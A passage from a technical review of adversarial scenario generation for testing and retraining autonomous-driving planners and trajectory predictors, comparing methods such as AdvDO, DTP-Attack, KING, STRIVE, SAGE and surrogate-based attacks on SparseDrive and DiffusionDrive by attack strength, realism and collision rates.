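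A simpler defence is to average the predictor's output over noisy copies of its input. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested this on recordings from German roundabouts, using the attack that also constrains the future. A shift of at most 25 centimetres raised Trajectron++'s error from 0.116 to 4.989 metres, so the effect is not always as small as it was on left turns. The error of ADAPT, another predictor, rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres. Adding noise to the controls during both training and testing cut Trajectron++'s error under attack to 0.487 metres, but more than tripled its error without an attack, to 0.376 metres.

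### What the attacker has to know

Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the predictor's weights and every road user's past and future trajectories, because they want to study the strongest possible adversary. A tester who owns the predictor and works with recordings has all this information, but a hostile driver on a real road would not.

The attack works almost as well without the other cars' actual future trajectories. Zhang and colleagues replaced these with forecasts in 75 scenes and kept 95% of the attack's effect, because the forecast depends mostly on the adversarial agent's own motion.

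The attack also does not depend heavily on access to the model's weights. A black-box search by Zhang and colleagues did about as well as gradient descent, although it needed larger perturbations. Their attack on a single Apolloscape forecast changes six positions, or 12 numbers, so a gradient helps less than it does in KING's much larger searches.

An attacker can also optimize against one predictor and use the result on another. In AdvDO's tests, at least 77% of the effect carried over between versions of the same predictor with and without a map. When Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between different predictors, the error on the new predictor was only 16% to 65% of the error on the original.

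*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only a yes-or-no answer on whether the forecast error exceeded a chosen threshold, so it needs no access to the model's weights or numerical scores. The search starts with a large random change that succeeds, then moves step by step towards the original trajectory. It also takes sideways steps to explore the boundary between success and failure, and rejects any step that would make the attack fail. With up to 1,000 queries per scene, it made a car appear to turn, accelerate or brake in 41% to 81% of cases, with the lowest rate for Trajectron++ with a map. In a separate test, it multiplied average forecast errors by 1.9 to 4.2.

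Like AdvDO, DTP-Attack compares the forecast with the recorded future, so whoever answers its yes-or-no queries must know that future and see the predictor's output. The attack doesn't need gradients, but these requirements would still make it hard to use against a stranger's car. It was also tested only on forecasts, without a planner.

Li and colleagues search for attacks without a vehicle model and check the motion against one only afterwards. They expect the motion to remain realistic because it stays close to the original, but closeness does not guarantee this. In the left-turn tests, recorded at ten positions per second, an attack that moved positions by an average of only 20 centimetres required an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than five times that of gravity.

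## Distilled surrogates: gradients through a camera-based planner's own planning head

AdvDO can differentiate through the ego vehicle's trajectory predictor because the predictor takes positions as input. An end-to-end planner is a single network that turns camera images into a trajectory, so computing gradients from its output back to positions again requires differentiating the renderer. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues replace the camera input with a small network that reads a top-down description of the scene. They search for attacks on this differentiable substitute, render only the finished attacks as video, and retrain the real planner on them.

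They tested the method on two planners, SparseDrive (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and DiffusionDrive (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The versions they tested both take images from six cameras and were trained on nuScenes recordings.

### Keeping the renderer out of the search

Some attacks on end-to-end planners need no renderer. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes attacks that add imperceptible noise to the model's input, so the gradient only has to reach that input. An adversarial agent can change the image only by driving differently, so the search also needs the derivative of the pixels with respect to the agent's position. Attacks through differentiable renderers exist, but according to the survey *RenderBender* (2024), they mainly target image classifiers and object detectors.

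Seyam and colleagues render with MagicDriveV2, a diffusion model that generates video from a map and the bounding boxes of road users. Each clip takes 1.4 GPU-hours and contains 65 frames from each of six cameras, or about 530 million pixels in total. Their search makes up to 60 attempts per scene with 40 gradient steps each, so rendering at every step could take 3,360 GPU-hours per scene, or 140 days on one GPU. Differentiating through the renderer would add to that.

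Seyam and colleagues estimate that even a gradient-free search with one clip per attempt would take about 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 scenes. With the surrogate, the search takes about 30 GPU-hours for all 50, and rendering the results takes another 70.

These figures depend on the renderer. *RiskStage* reconstructs a recorded scene from small 3D blobs called Gaussians, which a GPU can draw quickly. It produces a complete adversarial scenario in 112 seconds on average, while two methods based on video generation took 1,247 and 1,487 seconds on the same type of GPU. Its images come at 2 frames per second instead of 12, so the comparison with MagicDriveV2 is only rough. This kind of rendering is also differentiable and may make a direct attack on a camera-based planner practical. RiskStage doesn't attempt one because its search uses the ego vehicle's recorded motion instead of a planner.

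### Copying the planning head

An end-to-end planner of this type has two parts. A perception module turns the images into context features $c$, which are lists of numbers describing the road and the other road users. A planning head $f_{\text{head}}$ turns these features into the ego vehicle's trajectory $\tau$. Seyam and colleagues copy the planning head, freeze its weights, and put a new network, the adapter $A_\theta$, in front of it:

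$$\hat\pi(b) = f_{\text{head}}(A_\theta(b)).$$

The input $b$ is the exact BEV state from the dataset's annotations. It contains the boxes and past motion of the other road users, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state, and the navigation command. The adapter has 0.83 million weights, compared with 86.2 million for SparseDrive and 92.1 million for DiffusionDrive.

To train the adapter, Seyam and colleagues ran the real planner on nuScenes and recorded its features and trajectories. They then minimized

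$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert A_\theta(b) - c \rVert^2 + 0.1\, \lVert \hat\pi(b) - \tau \rVert^2.$$

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. The first loss term makes the adapter's output resemble the features that the planning head normally receives. The second penalizes errors that alter the planned trajectory, since errors in the features vary widely in how much they affect it.

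With the surrogate, the search can follow the indirect path that KING leaves out. If $u$ stands for the adversarial agent's controls, the planned trajectory changes with them at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \hat\tau}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial f_{\text{head}}}{\partial c}\, \frac{\partial A_\theta}{\partial b}\, \frac{\partial b}{\partial u}.$$

The last factor comes from the bicycle model and the first from the planner's own head. The middle factor is an approximation, and training does not constrain it directly, because the loss is computed on features and trajectories but not on their derivatives. Seyam and colleagues confirmed that the copied head reproduces the planner's trajectory from recorded features, and that the gradients are finite and similar in size across scenes. These tests do not show that the gradients point in the right direction. A tester could check the direction by moving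 the other car slightly in a few rendered scenes and comparing the change in the real planner's trajectory with the change the surrogate predicts.

The method needs white-box access to the planning head. The tester doesn't have to differentiate through the perception module, which only has to run and expose its features. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* objects that white-box attacks assume complete knowledge of the planner, which an outside attacker rarely has. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) accordingly tests the planners UniAD and VAD with both white-box and black-box attacks. The objection matters little here, because anyone who can retrain a planner already has its weights.

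### Softening the choice of trajectory

On nuScenes, DiffusionDrive starts from 18 typical trajectories, adds some noise, and refines them in two steps. It then executes the one with the highest confidence score. A small movement of another car changes the scores but usually not which trajectory scores highest, so the derivative of the choice is zero.

Seyam and colleagues soften the choice in the surrogate. They don't give the formula, but a common one is a weighted average of the candidate trajectories,

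$$\hat\tau = \sum_k w_k \tau_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\kappa}},$$

where $s_k$ is the score of trajectory $\tau_k$ and a smaller $\kappa$ makes the average closer to the original choice. An average can be misleading when the candidates differ widely. If one candidate passes a stopped car on the left, another passes it on the right, and both have the same score, their average runs straight into the car. The search could then aim at a path that DiffusionDrive would never take.

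SparseDrive also scores several trajectories and executes the best. Before choosing, it zeroes the score of any trajectory that would collide with another car's predicted path (Sun and colleagues). Seyam and colleagues mention softening this choice only for DiffusionDrive. If SparseDrive's choice stays hard in its surrogate, the gradient shows how an attack changes the chosen trajectory but not how it could make the planner switch to a worse one.

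### Is perception reliable enough to leave out?

The surrogate receives the exact positions of the other cars, so it can't reproduce a crash that happens because the planner failed to detect a car. Seyam and colleagues checked how common such crashes are on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark of imminent collisions. They counted a car as detected if the planner's recall for it was at least 50% at distances of 5 to 35 metres. DiffusionDrive had detected the other car in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. With a threshold of 70%, the shares were 89.3% and 92.5%.

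*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, had found the same weakness in UniAD. When a stationary car blocked the lane, UniAD's unprocessed plans led to a collision in 87.8% of runs. With a simple rule that braked for anything UniAD detected ahead, only 9.6% of runs ended in a collision.

This is good evidence that missed detections cause few of the crashes, but a planner can detect a car and still misjudge its motion. If it underestimates the speed of an oncoming car it has detected, the crash still counts as a planning failure, although the surrogate would have received the correct speed.

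The heads also use information that a list of boxes and lanes doesn't contain. SparseDrive's head receives a summary of the front camera image, partly to account for obstacles that its detector misses. DiffusionDrive's head reads image features directly. The adapter has to estimate these features from the BEV state, so the surrogate can't respond to an obstacle that nobody annotated.

### How closely the surrogate matches the planner

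Seyam and colleagues compared each surrogate with its planner on 5,119 samples of ordinary nuScenes driving held out from training. They counted a sample as a collision if the planned trajectory hit anything within three seconds.

| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, surrogate's path to planner's path | 0.620 m | 0.643 m |
| Average distance, human driver's path to planner's path | 0.609 m | 0.575 m |
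| Precision: share of predicted collisions that are real | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| Recall: share of real collisions that are predicted | 0.573 | 0.544 |

The distances are a weak test of how well the surrogate matches the planner. Seyam and colleagues note that the surrogate's error is about the same size as the distance between the planner's path and the human driver's. But the recorded human path still predicts the planner's path slightly better than the surrogate does.

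The collision figures are more convincing. Only about 1.5% of samples end in a real collision, so a surrogate that guessed at random would have a precision of about 0.015. The percentages imply that SparseDrive collided in about 82 samples and its surrogate in 78, with 47 in common. DiffusionDrive collided in about 68 and its surrogate in 55, with 37 in common. The surrogates reproduce some of their planners' specific mistakes but miss almost half of them. Seyam and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable in a scene generator because a missed weakness only reduces coverage.

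### One run of the attack

Like KING, the search optimizes controls through the bicycle model. It alters only one car, with one pair of controls per video frame, for a total of 130 variables. It inserts the new trajectory into the BEV state and runs the surrogate at several points along that trajectory, so the predicted ego path changes as the attack develops.

The cost function draws the adversarial agent towards the predicted ego path and includes a timing term. Without that term, the search would accept a car that crosses the path three seconds after the ego vehicle has passed. Further terms keep the agent on the road, away from other road users, and within realistic limits on steering, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

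Each run takes 40 Adam steps and adjusts all the controls together. The search uses the planner's output to aim for a collision, whereas AdvDO rewards any large forecast error.

### A grid of different attacks

Where RADIUM relies on sampling to find varied failures, Seyam and colleagues use MAP-Elites, a search algorithm from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a few properties in which solutions should differ and divides their range into a grid. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

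1. Choose a stored solution at random and alter it.
2. Measure its quality and its chosen properties.
3. Store it in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

A poor solution can survive because it is the best of its kind, and changing it may later produce a good solution elsewhere in the grid. This helps the search escape local optima, although Mouret and Clune note that some cells may stay empty.

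For the attacks, the two properties are the contact time-gap, which describes the timing of the encounter, and the angle from which the adversarial agent approaches. The grid has 5 × 5 cells, and each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle. Each attempt is a full gradient run, and the search makes at most 60 runs, or 2.4 per cell on average. It stops early after 15 runs without improvement.

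Seyam and colleagues describe using the gradient only for the collision cost, so nothing pushes an attack towards an empty cell. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) presents a version of MAP-Elites that also uses the gradients of the chosen properties, and it clearly outperformed the standard algorithms on the paper's benchmarks. This version might suit the search for attacks if their timing and angle are also differentiable.

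Seyam and colleagues keep only the attack from each base scene that comes closest to the ego vehicle, so the grid adds less variety to the training data than it might seem to. The 50 scenes vary because the base scenes differ and because different kinds of attack work best in different scenes.

The attacks on SparseDrive include cut-ins, head-on approaches and cars that brake in front. Those on DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches. Seyam and colleagues interpret this as a weakness specific to DiffusionDrive. However, in their NeuroNCAP tests, the unmodified DiffusionDrive crashed in 57% of the runs with an oncoming car, more than in any other category. The search therefore largely missed a kind of failure that the real planner has. The reason could be the surrogate's low recall or the rule of keeping only the closest attack.

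### Solving for an escape

For each attack, Seyam and colleagues hold the adversarial agent's motion fixed and search for an ego trajectory that stays as far from the agent as possible. The trajectory must also stay on the road and within the vehicle's limits, avoid other road users, and continue along the route. They use a second MAP-Elites grid, with one axis from braking to accelerating and the other from left to right, to produce several different escapes. The escape with the largest clearance becomes the training label.

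They reject 15% of attacks as unavoidable because no trajectory clears the agent by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. This margin is strict, since two cars side by side in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes are less than 4 metres apart, even measured from centre to centre. The rule probably rejects some attacks that a driver could escape by changing lanes, and it favours labels that keep an unusually wide distance from the agent.

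Seyam and colleagues rendered the accepted attacks and ran the unmodified planners on them. SparseDrive collided with the adversarial agent in 32 of 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50, so more than half of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the real planner. This is an open-loop result because the clips are fixed videos. They don't report how often SparseDrive crashes in the scenes built against DiffusionDrive, or the reverse. Those rates would show how specific the attacks are to each planner before any retraining.

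### Collision rates after retraining

Seyam and colleagues mixed each planner's 50 scenes with ordinary nuScenes data, repeating them until they made up about 14% of the samples, and trained only layers in the planning head. They compared the result with three other sets of 50 scenes from the same renderer:

- **Recovery scenes** have no adversarial agent. They start with the ego vehicle off its normal path and teach it to return.
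- **Rule-based scenes** place a stationary or oncoming car on the ego vehicle's route.
- **Challenger-style scenes** follow Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, who search for near misses around the recorded ego path without using a planner. The label is the recorded path, which doesn't react to the other car.

The table gives closed-loop collision rates on NeuroNCAP. The rates for the modified planners are averages over three fine-tuning runs, with standard deviations where Seyam and colleagues report them.

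| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 34.7% ± 3.7 |
| Rule-based | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 34.3% ± 1.5 |
| Challenger-style | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 4.5 |
| Built against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Built against this planner | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 19.2% ± 4.6 |

The targeted scenes cut the collision rate by 56% for SparseDrive and 49% for DiffusionDrive. On ordinary nuScenes driving, collision rates stayed about the same, and SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path grew by 6 centimetres.

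Part of the lead over the rule-based scenes comes from better labels, since those scenes were originally labeled with escapes from a different planning method. When Seyam and colleagues relabeled those scenes with their own solved escapes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. That accounts for 3.5 of the 15.1 points between the two datasets and leaves 11.6 for the attacks. They didn't repeat this test with SparseDrive, where the gap is only 5.7 points.

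Targeted training did less well in the open-loop test on Challenger's scenes. It lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.67% to 1.02%, but all three baselines had lower rates, between 0.63% and 0.86%. Seyam and colleagues conclude that this test doesn't track closed-loop safety. Training on the recovery scenes supports this, because it halved the rate even though those scenes contain no adversarial agent. Challenger uses the same kind of renderer as the training scenes, so the improvement may only reflect DiffusionDrive adapting to rendered images.

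### Do planner-specific gradients matter?

If the attacks exploit weaknesses of a particular planner, each planner should improve most when trained on scenes optimized against it, and both did. SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement when trained on DiffusionDrive's scenes. DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points when trained on SparseDrive's scenes. Its collision rate was then 30.8%, the same as with rule-based scenes and solved escapes, so attacks optimized against SparseDrive apparently helped it no more than scripted ones.

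For each planner, every fine-tuning run on its own scenes scored higher than every run on the other planner's scenes. One set of scenes being better overall can't explain this, because the better set would have helped both planners more. With three runs on each set, chance would produce this separation one time in 20 for a single planner. However, these runs repeat only the fine-tuning. Each planner has a single set of 50 scenes, so nobody knows how much the result would vary with a new search.

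Xu and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this one. They tested four planners, including SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and found that when they selected scenes in which one planner failed, others also failed in a substantial share of them. The two findings are compatible, since a scene can be dangerous for both planners even if one learns more from it than the other. Selecting scenes by failure also favors harder ones, which would cause more crashes with any planner.

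Seyam and colleagues further conclude that the gradients carry the planner-specific information, but their experiments don't establish this. The surrogate influences an attack in two ways. Its predicted path gives the adversarial agent a target, and its derivatives show how that path will shift as the agent moves. A search could use the predicted path but hold it fixed during each gradient step, as KING does with the ego vehicle's positions, and its attacks would still depend on the planner. Seyam and colleagues report no such test, and in KING's experiments the gradient with those positions held fixed did about as well as the full gradient.

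They also don't report a black-box search on the surrogate, which would need no rendering either. The 4,300 GPU-hours they quote for gradient-free search are for the real planner. The saving in compute therefore comes from replacing the renderer, and it is unclear how much the gradient adds to it.

### Two related planners and one benchmark

The nuScenes version of DiffusionDrive starts from SparseDrive's trained perception weights and replaces its planning module (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Supplementary Material for DiffusionDrive*). Because the two planners differ mainly in their planning heads, the exchange is more informative about that component. It provides little evidence about planners with a different kind of perception.

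NeuroNCAP also covers a narrow range of scenarios. Ljungbergh and colleagues built them by hand from 14 nuScenes sequences and removed all other moving road users. Each scenario has one stationary, oncoming or crossing car on a collision course, and that car doesn't react to the ego vehicle. Seyam and colleagues' training scenes also have a single adversarial agent, which is never a pedestrian or cyclist.

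A planner can do well in such a test by braking more readily, since no car behind could hit it. NeuroNCAP gives 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 for reducing the impact speed. The largest gains, about 1.5 points for each planner, came in scenarios with a crossing car, where braking is enough. With an oncoming car, the ego vehicle has to steer, and the gains were only 0.3 points for SparseDrive and 0.6 for DiffusionDrive. In those scenarios, SparseDrive did better after training on rule-based or Challenger-style scenes than on its own scenes.

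*CriticalScenes* suggests that SparseDrive can improve about as much without targeted attacks. Each of its 100 training scenarios puts a moving or stationary car in the recorded ego path, without using a planner to design the conflict, and supplies an escape as the label. SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, a 46% reduction, compared with a 56% reduction for the targeted scenes. The method also gave SparseDrive nine additional evasive trajectories to choose from. The reported result is somewhat inflated because it comes from the training stage that did best in closed loop. UniAD improved only modestly.

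The unmodified SparseDrive has a collision rate of 52.7% in one study and 28.0% in the other, on nominally the same benchmark. Differences in set-up evidently affect the collision rate as much as the retraining does, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

Seyam and colleagues don't report a new attack on the retrained planners. Such an attack would take little extra work, because fine-tuning leaves perception unchanged. A tester could probably put the retrained head behind the existing adapter and rerun the 30-hour search.

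## Physically possible and humanly plausible driving compared

The methods covered so far all limit how adversarial agents may drive, but "realistic" can mean several things, and an attack can be realistic in one sense but not another. Driving is physically possible if a real car could do it, lawful if the car stays on the road and obeys traffic rules, and humanly plausible if a driver in that situation might well choose it.

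### What the usual safeguards secure

The bicycle model and the limits that testers add to it help only to keep driving physically possible. Map penalties help make it lawful in some respects. KING's off-road term does not account for lane directions, traffic lights or right of way, so it does not penalize the wrong-way driving that Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge.

A car can stay within physical limits and keep to its lane without driving in a humanly plausible way. For example, few drivers would brake gently to a halt on an empty road. Plausible driving also isn't always lawful, since many people drive slightly above the speed limit. Participants in AdvDO's human study judged only whether trajectories broke traffic rules, so the study tested lawfulness rather than plausibility.

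An experiment in *KG-ASG* tests physical limits and traffic rules separately and together. KG-ASG picks attacks from 32 candidate trajectories and discards those that fail its filters. Without filters, 58.8% of attacks exceeded the acceleration limit and 7.4% left the road. Filtering by traffic rules alone cut road departures to 0.8%, but 89.8% of attacks exceeded the acceleration limit. Filtering by physical limits alone lowered that share to 13.0%, but collisions with uninvolved objects were as common as without filters. With both filters, 92.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 96.2% without any, so requiring physically possible and mostly lawful driving weakened the attacks only slightly.

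A filter also enforces plausibility more reliably than a penalty, because an optimizer can accept a penalty in exchange for a collision. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* introduces SAGE, a generator that learns to prefer any trajectory that complies with the map over any that doesn't. Nearly 90% of its trajectories complied. A weighted map penalty did worse, and without a map term the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road.

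### STRIVE: searching a learned traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) directly compared optimizing controls with searching a model of human driving. Its method, STRIVE, uses a neural network trained on the cars and trucks in nuScenes. The network represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a latent vector of 32 numbers. A decoder turns the vectors of all vehicles into accelerations, which a bicycle model turns into motion. The network also estimates how likely each vector is, given the map and the previous two seconds.

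STRIVE runs gradient descent on the latent vectors of all the cars at once. Its collision term is a distance weighted towards the closest car and timestep. Further terms penalize unlikely vectors, departures from the original scene, collisions between other cars, and driving off the road.

The planner can be a black box because STRIVE differentiates through a stand-in for the ego vehicle. It adds the stand-in to the traffic model and fits it to the real planner's latest rollout. At the end of successful searches, the stand-in was on average 0.28 metres from a replayed ego vehicle and 1.23 metres from one driven by a rule-based planner.

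Rempe and colleagues first selected just under 500 scenes in which a collision seemed achievable. STRIVE caused a collision with the replayed ego vehicle in 43.7% of them, and a second optimization found an escape for 82.4% of these collisions. The rule-based planner, which replanned five times a second, collided in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% in the original traffic. An escape existed for 86.8% of the planner's collisions.

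### The Bicycle baseline

The alternative, which Rempe and colleagues call Bicycle, directly optimizes one car's accelerations. It runs Adam for 300 iterations and targets the planner's actual trajectory. Its objective combines the distance to the ego vehicle with penalties for strong acceleration, hitting other cars and leaving the road. Bicycle resembles KING, but it controls a single car that the tester chooses in advance.

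The table covers the 139 scenes in which both methods hit the replayed ego vehicle.

| | Bicycle | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Negative log-likelihood under the traffic model (lower is more typical) | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Solvable scenarios | 73.4% | 83.5% |

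An average acceleration of 2 m/s² is well within what a car can do, so the table mostly compares how ordinary the driving is. STRIVE does better on every measure. The difference in solvable scenarios is 14 scenes, more than chance would usually produce, but the difference in how often cars leave the road is only 8 scenes and could be due to chance.

Some details of the test favour STRIVE. Its traffic model measures the likelihood, and its optimizer searches for the escapes. The optimizer must first reproduce Bicycle's attack with latent vectors, which is probably harder for unusual driving. STRIVE can also move every car in the scene, while Bicycle must leave the others on their recorded paths. But the acceleration figures don't depend on the traffic model, and they still favour STRIVE by a factor of two.

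Other details favour Bicycle. It runs for 100 more iterations than STRIVE and targets the true ego trajectory instead of an estimate. Rempe and colleagues also chose Bicycle's attacker using samples from the traffic model, which a tester without such a model couldn't do.

Rempe and colleagues give no overall collision rate for Bicycle. STRIVE's 43.7% corresponds to roughly 215 scenes, so Bicycle also succeeded in about two thirds of the scenes where STRIVE did. It is unknown how often Bicycle succeeded where STRIVE failed, and a comparison limited to shared successes excludes any such successes.

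The comparison also leaves out planners that react. Rempe and colleagues assumed that Bicycle would need gradients through the rule-based planner, and they estimated these gradients by rerunning the planner with small changes. This was about 40 times slower and took several hours per scenario, so they tested Bicycle only on the replayed ego vehicle. A test against the rule-based planner would have been practical with KING's shortcut, which treats the ego vehicle's positions as constants.

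### How far the learned model restrains the attacker

STRIVE mostly applies its likelihood penalty to bystanders. The nuScenes recordings contain no collisions, so the traffic model assigns a low likelihood to driving that is about to cause one, and a strong penalty would discourage it. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty's weight for a likely attacker to as little as one two-hundredth of its full value.

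In the ablations against the rule-based planner, removing the likelihood penalty barely changed the attacker's negative log-likelihood, which was 503 instead of 517 in the 33 scenes where all versions caused a collision. Restoring the penalty's full weight for attackers, in versions without the term for staying near the original scene, lowered it from 612 to 110, while the collision rate fell only from 34.6% to 30.5%. These averages cover different sets of collisions, but they suggest that attackers could behave much more typically with only a modest drop in the collision rate.

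In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues object that STRIVE can send cars into the wrong lane. STRIVE's cost function allows this because its map term penalizes only leaving the drivable area and the learned model barely restrains the attacker. One example in the STRIVE paper shows a car pulling into oncoming traffic, and head-on collisions were the most common type generated. Rempe and colleagues attribute this to the planners, since the replayed ego vehicle doesn't react and the rule-based planner can't change lanes.

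A learned model can also reject driving that people do. STRIVE has trouble making a parked car pull out, because this is rare in its training data. Likelihood under the model measures how common a manoeuvre was in the recordings, but a tester may be looking for rare ones.

### KING's scores in the SAGE and KG-ASG tables

Two later studies include KING in tables that score attack strength and realism separately. *SAGE* tested it on 370 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *KG-ASG*, which describes its comparisons with other methods as "protocol-level", repeats the KING figures from *SAGE* unchanged, so the two tables contain only one measurement of KING.

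The penalties and distances in the table below are for attacks on the replayed ego vehicle. The distances measure how much the attackers' accelerations and turning rates differ from those in the recordings. The position attack is from Zhang, Hu and colleagues, adapted to cause collisions.

| Method | Success, replayed ego | Success, reacting ego | Kinematic penalty | Object-collision penalty | Line-crossing penalty | Acceleration distance | Turning-rate distance |
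|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 40.85% | 19.14% | 3.43 | 3.13 | 6.06 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Position attack | 70.46% | 19.40% | 2.78 | 2.55 | 10.16 | 1.75 | 0.27 |
| CAT | 94.85% | 30.33% | 3.14 | 2.47 | 9.08 | 1.56 | 0.23 |
| SAGE, most aggressive setting | 76.15% | 28.42% | 2.48 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.10 | 0.18 |
| KG-ASG | 92.60% | 39.00% | 3.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.22 | 0.23 |

KING is a weak attack with poor individual trajectories, yet its accelerations are the closest overall to real driving. This may be because a weak attack leaves most accelerations nearly unchanged, while a few extreme trajectories raise the average penalty. SAGE's mildest setting fits this explanation, with a turning-rate distance of only 0.05 and a success rate of 16.26%.

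Under the formula and weights in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, the kinematic penalty has a minimum of about 1.87, the score of a stationary car. KING scores 1.56 above this minimum and SAGE 0.61, a larger relative difference than their raw scores suggest. KG-ASG's near-zero map penalties are expected, since its filters reject attacks that break map rules.

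The test differs from KING's original set-up in important ways. SAGE's developers wrote their own version of KING and ran it for 100 Adam steps. They built each attack against a recording, so even the reacting ego vehicle could respond only in the final rollout.

They also replaced KING's cost with SAGE's reward. For a near miss, this reward is $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance in metres between the cars' centres. Its slope is 55 times smaller at 30 metres than at 10, so it gives a distant attacker almost no incentive to approach the ego vehicle, and the realism penalty can easily outweigh it. KING's cost uses the average distance, so its slope doesn't shrink in this way.

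In SAGE's table, KING's speed distribution is 255.5 away from the recordings, while the other methods are between 6 and 10, so KING's figure may be an error. If the unit is metres per second, the cars would have needed a constant acceleration of about 60 m/s², and the kinematic penalty would be in the hundreds instead of 3.43.

KING's penalty for spinning and excessive turning, 5.88 compared with 1.43 for SAGE, also looks wrong for a bicycle model with normal steering limits. With a minimum turning radius of 4 metres, the part of the penalty for turning too fast at low speed could contribute at most 0.75. The rest would have to come from cars turning through well over half a circle within eight seconds. Either the attackers drove in loops, or the re-implementation let them turn more tightly than a real car can. These scores are therefore poor evidence about KING as Hanselmann and colleagues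 designed it.

### Plausible attackers in training

SAGE's developers also trained driving policies against several kinds of attacker. When tested against SAGE's own attacks, the policy trained with SAGE collided in 31% of scenes, compared with 37% for the policy trained with CAT, 33% for the one trained with a scripted attacker and 44% for the one trained without attacks.

The policies differed more in speed. The one trained with SAGE averaged 8.98, similar to the 8.77 of the policy trained without an attacker. The policies trained with CAT and the scripted attacker averaged 6.85 and 5.99, and they completed less of their routes. This supports the concern that training against implausible attackers makes a planner overly cautious. However, SAGE also made its attacks stronger during training, which may account for part of the benefit. On CAT's attacks, the CAT-trained policy had about the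 same collision rate as the SAGE-trained one (29.8% and 30.7%).

### Guiding a generator with the collision gradient

More recent generators start from traffic that is likely under a learned model and use a collision gradient to make it dangerous. Many are diffusion models, which turn random noise into trajectories over many small steps. During these steps, guidance shifts the unfinished trajectories along the gradient of a cost function. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* uses this approach with a black-box planner, so the gradient can change the adversary's motion but cannot pass through the planner.

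*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates all the accelerations and turning rates in a single pass, then applies the gradient to the finished controls. In each of 30 Adam steps, it simulates the cars with a vehicle model and backpropagates two losses to the controls. One loss draws selected cars towards others nearby, and the other keeps them on the road. The gradient doesn't pass through the neural network, so this stage is essentially KING's direct path with a generated starting point. RiskFlow doesn't test a separate planner, and it counts a collision between any two cars as a success.

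As evidence of realism, Li and colleagues report how often cars leave the road, how far they stray from their recorded paths, and how closely their accelerations and jerk match human driving. With five controlled cars, RiskFlow had 0.89% of vehicle states off the road, compared with 1.02% for a diffusion model with the same two cost functions. Its accelerations and jerk were also closer to human driving, with a distance of 7.69 compared with 11.08. Straying from the recorded path is a questionable measure of realism for attacks, because a car that drove past safely in the recording must leave that path to cause a crash.

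Adding the collision gradient to the map cost raised the share of scenes with a collision by only one or two percentage points, for example from 44% to 46% with five controlled cars. Without any guidance, the generator produced collisions in 49% of the same scenes, so most of the collisions seem to come from the generator's own errors.

RiskFlow's driving may stay realistic largely because the attack barely changes it. With a learning rate of 0.001, 30 Adam steps can change a normalized control by only about 0.03, which is 3% of a standard deviation if the normalization is the usual one. The same calculation for KING's main experiment gives a change of nearly half of full throttle.

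Li and colleagues also tested STRIVE. When all methods replanned every half second, it caused the most collisions regardless of how many cars were controlled. Its realism score fell from 0.62 with two controlled cars to 0.14 with ten, while RiskFlow's fell from 0.92 to 0.58. A learned traffic model evidently doesn't guarantee plausible driving when the optimizer can push many cars away from their usual behaviour.

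### Writing the scenario as a logical specification

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario in signal temporal logic instead of using a weighted cost, which doesn't define when an attack is acceptable. A specification might require the attacker to cut in with an unsafe gap but not hit an ego vehicle that hasn't yet reacted. A language model drafts the specification from a description, and a program checks it.

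The method searches for the smallest change to existing traffic that satisfies the specification. It converts the logical requirements into numerical scores and differentiates them through a simple unicycle model of the vehicle with respect to each car's acceleration and turning rate. It also explicitly limits speed, acceleration, sideways acceleration and curvature. Without the curvature limit, the unicycle model could turn on the spot.

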